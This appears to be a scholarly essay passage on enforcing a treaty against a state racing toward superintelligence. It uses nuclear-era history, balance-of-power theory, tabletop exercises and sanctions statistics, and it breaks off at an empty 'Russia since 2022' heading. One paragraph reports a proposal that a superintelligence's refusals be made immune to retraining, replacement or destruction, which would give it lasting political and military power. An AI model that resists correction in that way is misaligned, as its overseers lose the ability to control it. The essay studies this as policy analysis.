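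The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that the automatic penalties went well beyond the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study on which Baruch built his plan. Dean Acheson, one of the report's two sponsors, later wrote that Moscow could see the penalty clause only as a threat of war from an American-led alliance. Baruch had not specified who would carry out the penalties. His plan would have abolished the legal veto, but the United States would have kept a veto in practice, because it could have led a war against a Soviet violation while no other state could have punished an American one. Some delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

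The two governments also disagreed on who should move first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a control system was working, and it would give up its weapons in stages as international control advanced. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith, reported to Washington. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets wanted the ban before any serious negotiation on control.

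Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a programme to build one. Even if the United States had kept its word, it would still have known how to build more bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before it could check that nobody else was making them. In both cases, the side that moved first would have had to trust the other to finish, and a power-sharing treaty would create the same commitment problem.

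A better sequence might not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. The UN commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946. The Soviet Union abstained because it was unwilling to surrender its veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

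### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. No treaty governed nuclear weapons during those four years, so there was none to enforce, but the period is the closest precedent for one state holding a weapon that no rival could match.

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. Declassified records list 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Crews kept them unassembled, and about 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Soviet army in eastern Germany could threaten Western Europe, and American forces had shrunk too much since the war to defend it. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected the bombing to kill up to 2.7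 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the bombing to bring about a surrender or to keep the Soviet army from advancing quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East.

American officials used the bomb to win few concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with at the London conference of September 1945, but Molotov joked about it and gave way on nothing important. Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months, once an airlift had shown the city could hold out and a counter-embargo was hurting eastern Germany. Soviet troops did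 leave northern Iran in 1946, and Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe or on the airlift, but this is hard to prove, since Stalin may not have wanted to risk a war anyway.

The monopoly also did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and spies at Los Alamos gave him the design of the American plutonium bomb. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

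Several people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Truman never adopted such a policy, and in April 1950 NSC-68, a review of national security strategy, argued against it. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that even a successful one would not solve the political conflict.

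In the bargaining model, the United States was in the position of B and C. It was ahead and could see a rival's power about to rise, but it did not attack, because it would have lost Europe in a war that it might not have won. The threat to Western Europe gave the Soviet Union a kind of immunity even without a bomb. Today's remaining parties could protect themselves from a leader in the same way if they could still threaten something it valued as much as Washington valued Western Europe. But the comparison is less encouraging for enforcement, because if a state with the only atomic bombs would not attack to keep its rival from getting them, B and C may be even less willing to attack a leader that is already stronger than they are.

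### North Korea's withdrawal, 2003

Overwhelming strength does not guarantee enforcement either. In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. After inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994, American planners considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and commanders expected hundreds of thousands of casualties in a war.

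The United States instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea to accept. Koch and colleagues note that Washington moved from threats to inducements once the agreement was signed. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and on 10 January 2003 announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day, claiming it had already served the rest of its notice period ten years earlier.

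The US government was about to invade Iraq, China opposed punishment, and South Korea still had the most to lose from a war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the NPT, referred the matter to the Security Council in February. The Council could not agree on a response and imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By then, the Council had to persuade North Korea to give up a weapon it already had, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

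North Korea got away with the breach because it could do terrible damage to an ally of the strongest enforcer, which gave it a form of military immunity even before it had a bomb. Its first test came three years and nine months after it left the treaty. B and C might have less time to act against A, which would also have more ways to hurt them.

### Enforcement against Iran

Iran is still a party to the same treaty, but enforcers have used force against it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Their attacks are believed to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters report published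 by Newsmax.

The bombing was less successful against the uranium. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further to the roughly 90 percent that weapons need. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it had survived, and diplomats said that much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the IAEA could no longer verify how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, but the agency did not know its exact location.

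An attack on A could have a similar result. B and C might destroy its data centres but miss some copies of the trained model, which are far easier to hide than uranium. A would probably then expel their inspectors.

The procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran came close to the veto-free punishment Baruch wanted. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any participating state could restore the sanctions by reporting a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in September 2025. Russia and China could not block the decision, but they rejected its legality and refused to treat the sanctions as binding, so the procedure did not secure their help in enforcing it.

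A second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended without a deal. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. The board had put off the step three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and either could veto new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought some governments wanted to add legal pressure to a naval blockade and "economic strangulation", but he called the referral "an exercise in futility" (quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

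Iran may yet leave the NPT. During the war, legislators introduced a bill to withdraw. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one supporter, Ebrahim Rezaei, complaining that membership had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes. Lawmakers submitted another bill after the September referral. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, reaffirmed the policy of not building nuclear weapons but said Iran might withdraw in response to threats. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that withdrawal was still under debate on 13 November.

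Such statements are partly bargaining, and both outlets are sympathetic to Tehran. They still illustrate the assurance problem, because a government that expects to be bombed whether or not it complies has less reason to stay in a treaty. Although Iran was far weaker than its attackers and had spent years close to a bomb without building one, the attackers have had to fight twice and still do not know where all the uranium is.

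### Enforcement against an equal and a leader

Koch and colleagues compare Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles with breaches by North Korea, Iraq and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was by far the strongest of the four, yet only its breach ended in peaceful compliance. It had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle the radar, and refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while it stood. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed to take it down. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, but think Moscow might have held out longer without the change of leadership. They also doubt that America's allies would have insisted for so long if they had been parties to the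 treaty.

The United States could safely wait because the radar was never finished and would not have decided a war. B and C could not spend six years protesting while A trained a superintelligence. They would also need A to want something from them as much as Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West.

In December 2001 the United States, by then the world's only superpower, gave six months' notice that it was leaving the same treaty, as the text allowed and as A does in our opening case. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself free of START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never entered into force. Nobody imposed sanctions. Russia could tolerate the loss because its missiles would still overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build soon. The episode therefore offers little evidence about how states would respond if the leading state's withdrawal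 threatened their survival.

That difference could make enforcement more likely. Koch and colleagues conclude that unequal stakes may matter most, and in three of their four cases the violator generally cared more about its breach than the enforcers did about stopping it. Roberts observes that parties may not unite against a breach that does not endanger them. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea, for example, and East Asian states did little about Iraq. A forbidden superintelligence might endanger every party, giving B and C a much stronger motive to act than Britain and France had in 1927. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, which the French government did not do in 1936 with German troops on its border.

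A success rate is hard to draw from these histories because Koch and colleagues deliberately chose known violations, leaving out governments that wanted to cheat but were too afraid to try. They do think treaties with no violations are rare. Most of the violators were also weaker than the states trying to restrain them, yet enforcement often failed.

The violator's lead did not widen itself in any of these cases. Germany grew stronger after 1936, but its rivals could rearm too. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, partly because having a bomb did not help the United States invent the next one. An AI system might help its owner build a better one, so B and C could fall further behind in the time it took the Soviet Union to catch up.

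## Comparative history and exercises: whether the other states would combine

A single state is unlikely to be strong enough to punish an AI leader, so enforcement depends on whether several would act together. States *balance* when they resist a power that threatens to dominate them all, and *bandwagon* when they join the stronger side, hoping it will reward them or at least leave them alone. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances.

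Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, count an alliance as balancing only if its purpose is to check the state that might come to dominate the whole system. By this definition, if A is that state, a government that sides with A because it fears its neighbour B is bandwagoning with A, even if it sees the alliance as self-defence.

### Leaving the cost to others

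Suppose ten equal states remain in the treaty. Each values A's return to compliance at 10 units and loses 3 units if it joins an embargo. Every state that joins raises the chance that A gives in by ten percentage points. If all ten join, A gives in and each state gains 7 units overall, so they are all better off than if none had joined. But a state that joins raises its own expected benefit by only 1 unit and loses 3, so it does better by staying out whatever the others do.

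| Number of others who join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Economists call this *free-riding*. If all ten governments reason this way, nobody enforces the treaty, even though they all want A to comply.

Allies that expect to deal with each other for decades can often overcome free-riding, because a state that shirks today may get no help tomorrow. This works less well if there is only one breach to punish and A will be immune soon afterwards. Having one very large member also helps. If one of the ten could raise the chance of success by 50 points and lose 4 by doing so, it would gain by acting alone, and the other nine could leave the work to it. The United States has often carried most of the burden in Western coalitions, but it is also one of the two states most likely to be A. If it were A, the others would be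 tempted to leave enforcement to China.

### Eight international systems outside modern Europe

Many scholars have expected states to resist these temptations when their survival is at stake. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential of them, held that when one state becomes dominant, the others respond by restoring a balance, and that this had been true for as many centuries as we can contemplate. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

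Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested the theory on cases from outside modern Europe. The theory grew out of modern European history, so cases from there could not show that it holds in general. Their companion book has eight case studies. Two concern the rise of Rome, and the others cover the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also checked whether states had tried to balance, since the theory might be right about what governments attempt and wrong only about whether the attempts succeed.

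Free-riding is one of several reasons they give for failure. States often could not tell which of several ambitious powers was the real danger, and weakening one could clear the way for another. A strong but remote power also seemed less threatening than a weaker one next door. For example, about a dozen rulers, including the kings of Damascus and Israel, joined forces against Assyria in 853 BCE and checked its advance for a time. But when Damascus and Israel attacked the kingdom of Judah in the 730s, Judah's king asked Assyria for help. Assyria destroyed Damascus, took much of Israel and made Judah a tributary. When Judah rebelled a generation later, the Assyrian army devastated it.

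*Balancing in Ancient China* examines why rival states contained the kingdoms of Wei and Qi but not Qin, which conquered them all. In 284 BCE, a coalition that included Qin crushed Qi, removing one of the few states that could have stopped Qin later. Qin was also very good at breaking up alliances. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, its envoy Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was roughly 400 metres) if he broke with his ally Qi. The king did so, and Zhang Yi then claimed to have offered only six. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without its old ally, and lost.

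Two of the conditions that favoured ancient conquerors may also favour A. The first is the ability to turn gains into further strength. Kaufman and colleagues expect a balance to be easier to overturn when a state can do this, for instance by governing conquered land well enough to raise taxes and soldiers from it. An AI lead could grow in a similar way if better AI speeds up AI research. The second is a lack of outside powers. New powers from outside sometimes preserved a threatened balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe, but no such outsiders exist today because the AI race already involves the whole world.

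These eight systems are not a random sample, and several are famous because one state conquered the rest. Kaufman and colleagues also count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so their total includes arrangements that A's rivals might tolerate, such as the Chinese emperor's loose authority over Korea and Vietnam. The political scientist Daniel Nexon concludes in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory, though a weaker version might hold.

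Motin (2024) offers more encouraging evidence for B and C. He studied three historical systems, each with three great powers, and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. In one of them, China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century CE, Shu and Wu allied against Wei. But Shu and Wu also fought a war over territory. Wei eventually conquered Shu, and the dynasty that replaced Wei conquered Wu. B and C may therefore be quite likely to ally, but their alliance might not be strong or united enough to stop A.

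### Land powers, sea powers and the United States

Even in Europe, states did not balance against every leading power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined the alliances of the last five centuries and found that coalitions often formed against the strongest power within Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. Greater concentrations of sea power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and states allied with it more often than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. Nineteenth-century Britain could rule the oceans without provoking a hostile alliance, whereas a French or German army that could march into neighbouring countries threatened the other European states.

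A leader in AI could look like either kind of power. If it mainly sells AI services and leaves borders alone, other governments may treat it as a useful trading partner, as many treated Britain. That comparison could mislead them, because the British navy could not occupy Berlin or Moscow, whereas a superintelligence might give A the means to control any country. If governments wait to combine until A threatens their territory, A may already be able to carry out the threat.

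The United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 is the closest modern precedent. In the 2000s it accounted for more than 40 percent of the world's military spending, yet no alliance formed to contain it. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that balancing becomes harder as power becomes more concentrated, and that beyond a certain point it stops being a serious constraint on the leader. By then, states know that no coalition would be strong enough to justify the sacrifices of forming one. Geography also helped the United States. If China armed itself to match American power, it would alarm Japan and India long before it could threaten Washington. Most past coalitions formed to stop a state from becoming dominant, which is easier than bringing down one that already is.

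Waltz disagreed and called American dominance unnatural. He expected other states to restore a balance eventually, but could not say when. China's military build-up and its partnership with Russia are some evidence for his view. But China needed decades of growth, much of it through trade with the United States, and A's rivals may not have that long.

Other critics, including Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, think states were already resisting by milder means, which they call *soft balancing*. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander reply that this is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. The United States invaded anyway, which matters more to a treaty's enforcers than what the resistance is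 called.

Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold suggests that a coalition against A would be hard to time. While A's lead is small, a coalition could stop it, but few governments will be frightened enough to join one. Once the lead is large, more of them may be frightened, but they will also be more likely to think resistance is hopeless. The best time to combine is somewhere in between, and that period could be short if AI progress is fast.

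### The Vassal's Wager

Today's remaining parties would include many *middle powers*, countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but little chance of overtaking the United States or China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, in which Amadori and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence, suggests that such countries may make a "Vassal's Wager", allying themselves with one of the superpowers and hoping that it wins.

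The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival and then chooses to respect its ally. The ally would have no recourse if the patron chose otherwise. Suppose a government thinks its patron has a 50 percent chance of winning the race, then an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding war and a 50 percent chance of treating its allies well afterwards. The wager then has a 16 percent chance of success, which a government may still prefer to joining a coalition that it expects to fail. Each state that makes this choice moves its strength from the coalition to the leader, so the others have even less reason to stay.

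Governments already make milder versions of this choice. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for access to American AI when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build huge data centres. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to win large concessions. Those assets are valuable while American companies are short of them, but they would protect the Emirates much less against a state with superintelligence that could build its own power plants and no longer needed investors.

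### Bargaining while the leader still needs allies

In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a more ambitious strategy for middle powers, Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence, and imagines the United States then producing 99 percent of the world's output. But he thinks China could still win the race or the industrial expansion that follows. The United States therefore needs allies, and he advises them to demand, in return for their help, access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

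A demand like this needs a threat behind it. Davidson proposes that middle powers threaten to turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead of selling them to the United States. He admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider. He also suggests ways to give the United States more to lose by cutting its allies off, such as hosting American companies' data centres, buying large stakes in those companies, and using so much American AI that the companies would lose a major market. Countries with nuclear weapons should keep forces that can survive an attack. Davidson does not recommend that middle powers try to build frontier AI themselves, since they would find it very hard to catch up.

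All this leverage may disappear once the United States has superintelligence. Davidson proposes that allies obtain the means to disable American data centres if Washington breaks the deal. He also wants them to insist that American superintelligence refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But for the refusal to be binding, it would have to survive every attempt to retrain, replace or destroy the AI, so Americans would have to give the AI permanent political and military power. Davidson concedes that this might seem insane to them. Foreign inspectors would also struggle to verify that the refusal was binding, because they would need to know whether the AI could defeat any humans who tried to take back control.

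He warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait, and urges them to start pressing for safeguards now. His plan also depends on a close race between the United States and China. If China falls far behind, the United States needs its allies less, and they have no rival power to turn to. If Washington and Beijing make a deal, neither has to compete for other states' support.

Davidson's strategy would also do little to enforce a halt treaty. He says middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but warns that the country may refuse because it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI is low. Under the rest of his advice, middle powers would help the United States win the race in exchange for a share of the benefits. The strategy suits a power-sharing treaty better, but even there it is most useful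 for getting early concessions, such as chips and data centres on allied soil.

### Picking off members one by one

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers start a binding agreement without the superpowers and use it to put pressure on both of them. The agreement would spread the harm from American retaliation across all its members, but one reader objected that the United States could break up the group by pressing each member separately and making it attractive to leave early.

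The ten-state example shows how little A might have to pay to break the coalition. Suppose the embargo now works only if all ten states take part, because A could trade through any country that stays out. Each state still receives 7 if all take part, and free-riding is no longer tempting, since any absence ruins the embargo. But A can ruin it by paying one member slightly more than 7, although the ten together would lose 70. An embargo that worked with any eight of the ten would be harder to break, because A would have to win over three members, but it would also bring back some of the temptation to free-ride.

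Amadori and colleagues admitted that the first version of their proposal did not address this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a penalty of 5 would raise the price of a defection from 7 to 12. But the remaining members would have to impose the penalty after their embargo had already failed. They might prefer to settle with A themselves, and A could offer to protect the defector from them.

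Their other reply is that fear would hold the coalition together. They think it would be hard to tempt leaders who expect a superintelligent United States to end their country's independence even if all goes well. If each of the ten states valued A's compliance at 100 instead of 10, A would have to offer a member more than 97 to leave. A would also struggle to make the offer credible, because the member would be giving up its security for promises that A could break later. A would have to make a very large payment before the system was finished.

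This argument is strong if governments share the fear, but they may not. A government that has relied on American protection for decades may find it easier to imagine a generous American superintelligence than a hostile one. Others may expect AI to advance gradually, with plenty of time to change course. To break the coalition, A only has to offer enough to win over the most complacent member, and it will look for that member first. If the others suspect that someone is about to accept A's terms, they also have a reason to accept first.

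### What tabletop exercises can tell us

No state has yet faced this choice, so researchers have studied it through role-playing exercises. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, runs a series called Day After AGI. In these exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis in two rounds, usually as senior officials advising the American president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of combined participant time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

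The scenario closest to a treaty breach is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Players first learned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second round, an American company claimed to have already built it and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed that the first to reach it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action.

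All the players were advising the same president, so these games could not show whether other countries would form an alliance. But if people with the same briefing and national interest disagree this much about the danger, the governments of ten countries are likely to disagree more.

Games with several competing teams address more directly whether states would combine. In Intelligence Rising, players play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games held between 2020 and 2024 and concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Their conclusions rest on the experience of three lead facilitators, which is useful for spotting patterns but not for estimating how often or how early a coalition would form. The AI Futures Project, known for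 the forecast *AI 2027*, runs similar games in which some players also represent the AI systems.

Middle powers have also practised, but on different problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. The officials faced criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, rather than a state racing to superintelligence. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a day-long exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in 2025. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, draws on that exercise and describes its findings as preliminary.

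None of these games is good evidence of what governments would do. The designers decide in advance how powerful the AI is and how much time remains, which may determine whether resistance looks worthwhile. Players lose nothing themselves when their country loses, and they don't have to face voters or exporters whom an embargo would hurt. RAND uses the exercises mainly to find gaps in American preparations, and Smith and colleagues say they need many more runs before they can judge which policies are best.

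Games can still reveal practical difficulties that theories of alliance leave out. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. Teams took part from Poland and from their home countries. They were long-standing allies and nobody was offering them a better deal to leave, but they still struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. FDD quotes an observer's complaint that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other".

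## Statistics on sanctions: what economic isolation can do to a leader

If enough governments combine against A, they will probably begin with economic sanctions, which are less dangerous than force and which most of them have used before. Researchers have catalogued well over a thousand earlier cases. Their estimates of how often sanctions work range from about 4 to about 40 percent, mostly because they disagree about what counts as working.

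### Four ways of counting success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known count of how often sanctions work. It covers 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, divided into 204 observations because some episodes had several targets, aims or phases. Hufbauer and colleagues give each observation two scores out of four, one for how far the *sender*, the state imposing the sanctions, got what it wanted, and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success, which requires at least 3 on both. A case in which the sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions contributed little scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure. By this test, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time.

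Sanctions can count as a success in this sense even if the sender achieved only part of its aim or also used force. Robert Pape, who has also written about soft balancing, objected to this standard when he rechecked an earlier edition of the study. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, that edition had claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five, or about 4 percent of all the cases. Of the other 35, he concluded that military force had settled 18, that the target had never conceded in eight, and that six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a political decision. He thought the last three were too unclear to count.

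Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the study, defended it in *International Security*, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They were partly answering different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace war, while Elliott and her co-authors asked whether sanctions had contributed to a result that governments were often pursuing by several means at once. Pape's question is the relevant one if B and C hope to bring A back into the treaty without threatening to attack it.

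Two newer datasets cover many more cases. One, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), was compiled by the political scientist Clifton Morgan and others and covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. For each case, they recorded whether the target gave in completely or partly, the sender backed down, the two sides negotiated a settlement, or nothing changed. The success rate is much higher if settlements count as successes than if only concessions do. TIES also includes many commercial disputes of the kind Pape excluded, in which the target usually has less to lose by giving in.

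*The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) introduces the other dataset, which has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers judge each outcome against the sender's declared aims, relying largely on official statements and press reports. This may overstate how often sanctions succeed, since governments like to announce that their policies have worked. In a 2023 review, Morgan and two co-authors put the average success rate at about a third. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, gives about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20 percent for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods.

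### Threats that never become sanctions

Even the higher rates may understate how often the fear of sanctions changes what governments do. The sender threatened sanctions without imposing them in only 11 of Hufbauer and colleagues' episodes, and nine of those threats succeeded, partly because a sender whose threat works has no reason to go further. Many other successful threats are probably missing from the record, since a government that gives in to a private warning has good reason to keep quiet about it. Other governments may never commit the offence because they expect sanctions.

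Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a treaty. Fifty hold back because they expect sanctions, and another 20 start but stop after a private warning. The enforcers impose sanctions on the remaining 30, and nine of those give in. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 30 percent, although sanctions or the fear of them restrained 79 governments. The 30 sanctioned governments were also the hardest to influence, because the others had already backed down.

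Some failures are also missing from the record, because a sender may quietly drop a threat that nobody believed. The record does include the Western threat of sanctions against East Germany over the Berlin Wall in 1961. East Germany had Soviet support, the Western allies never carried out the threat, and the wall stood for three decades.

The hidden successes are also a poor guide to how a leader in AI would behave. In the mid-1970s, South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for defence, gave up plans for plants that could have produced plutonium for bombs after fairly mild American pressure. India depended on the United States much less, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the threat of American sanctions. A leader in AI would be more like India than South Korea.

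### Security demands and large targets

The success rate depends heavily on what the sender is asking for, as Hufbauer and colleagues' figures show.

| Sender's aim | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratization | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 31% |
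| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |

Modest changes include releasing a political prisoner. Halting a superintelligence project would belong with weakening a target's military potential, the category in which Hufbauer and colleagues put most efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions succeeded in 31 percent of cases in that category, but mostly when the sender also used covert action, military threats or force. Senders that did so succeeded in seven of 14 cases, while the others succeeded in only two of 15. These numbers are small and include both world wars, but they support Pape's doubts about sanctions as a substitute for force.

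Sanctions can also take years to work. Successful sanctions against a target's military potential lasted 6.2 years on average, and unsuccessful ones lasted 11.7. Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose the harshest measures at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its people. Some draft AI treaties provide for escalating penalties instead.

Almost none of this evidence comes from sanctions against a stronger economy. The target's economy was larger than the sender's in at most 16 cases, and in half of all cases the sender's was more than 100 times larger. Senders less than ten times the size of their targets still succeeded about a third of the time, but this is weak evidence that size hardly matters, because there are few such cases and some of the successes date from the world wars.

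The peacetime exceptions mostly involved something the target could not easily get elsewhere. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to deny Britain the credit it needed to defend the pound. In 1973 the Arab oil exporters had influence far beyond their economic size because they controlled so much of the world's oil. In the 1990s China made France stop selling arms to Taiwan, although its economy was only a third as large as France's. The scarce thing there was access to the Chinese market, and China asked France only to end one line of exports.

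Sanctions do not reliably work better when more countries impose them. Hufbauer and colleagues found the same average level of international cooperation in successes and failures across all cases. Cooperation was higher in the successes when the aim was to weaken a military or force another major policy change, which are the relevant aims here. Successes and failures differed more in whether the target had outside help. An outside power helped the target in 25 percent of the failed attempts to weaken a military and 11 percent of the successful ones. Tests on the TIES data showed a clearer benefit from working through an international institution, both when countries threatened sanctions and when they imposed them.

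These statistics would be even less useful if A were the United States, which was a sender in 140 of the 204 observations. Much of the record therefore covers sanctions that the country with the largest economy and the main reserve currency imposed on others. Sanctions that combined restrictions on finance, exports and imports succeeded in 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for trade restrictions alone, but other states would find it hard to cut the United States off from a financial system that runs largely on dollars.

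Even severe economic damage does not always make a leader give in. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that the UN embargo on Iraq cost the country about half its average annual output in the 1990s, far more than in any of their other cases. Iraqi troops still left Kuwait only when a war drove them out.

### Russia since 2022

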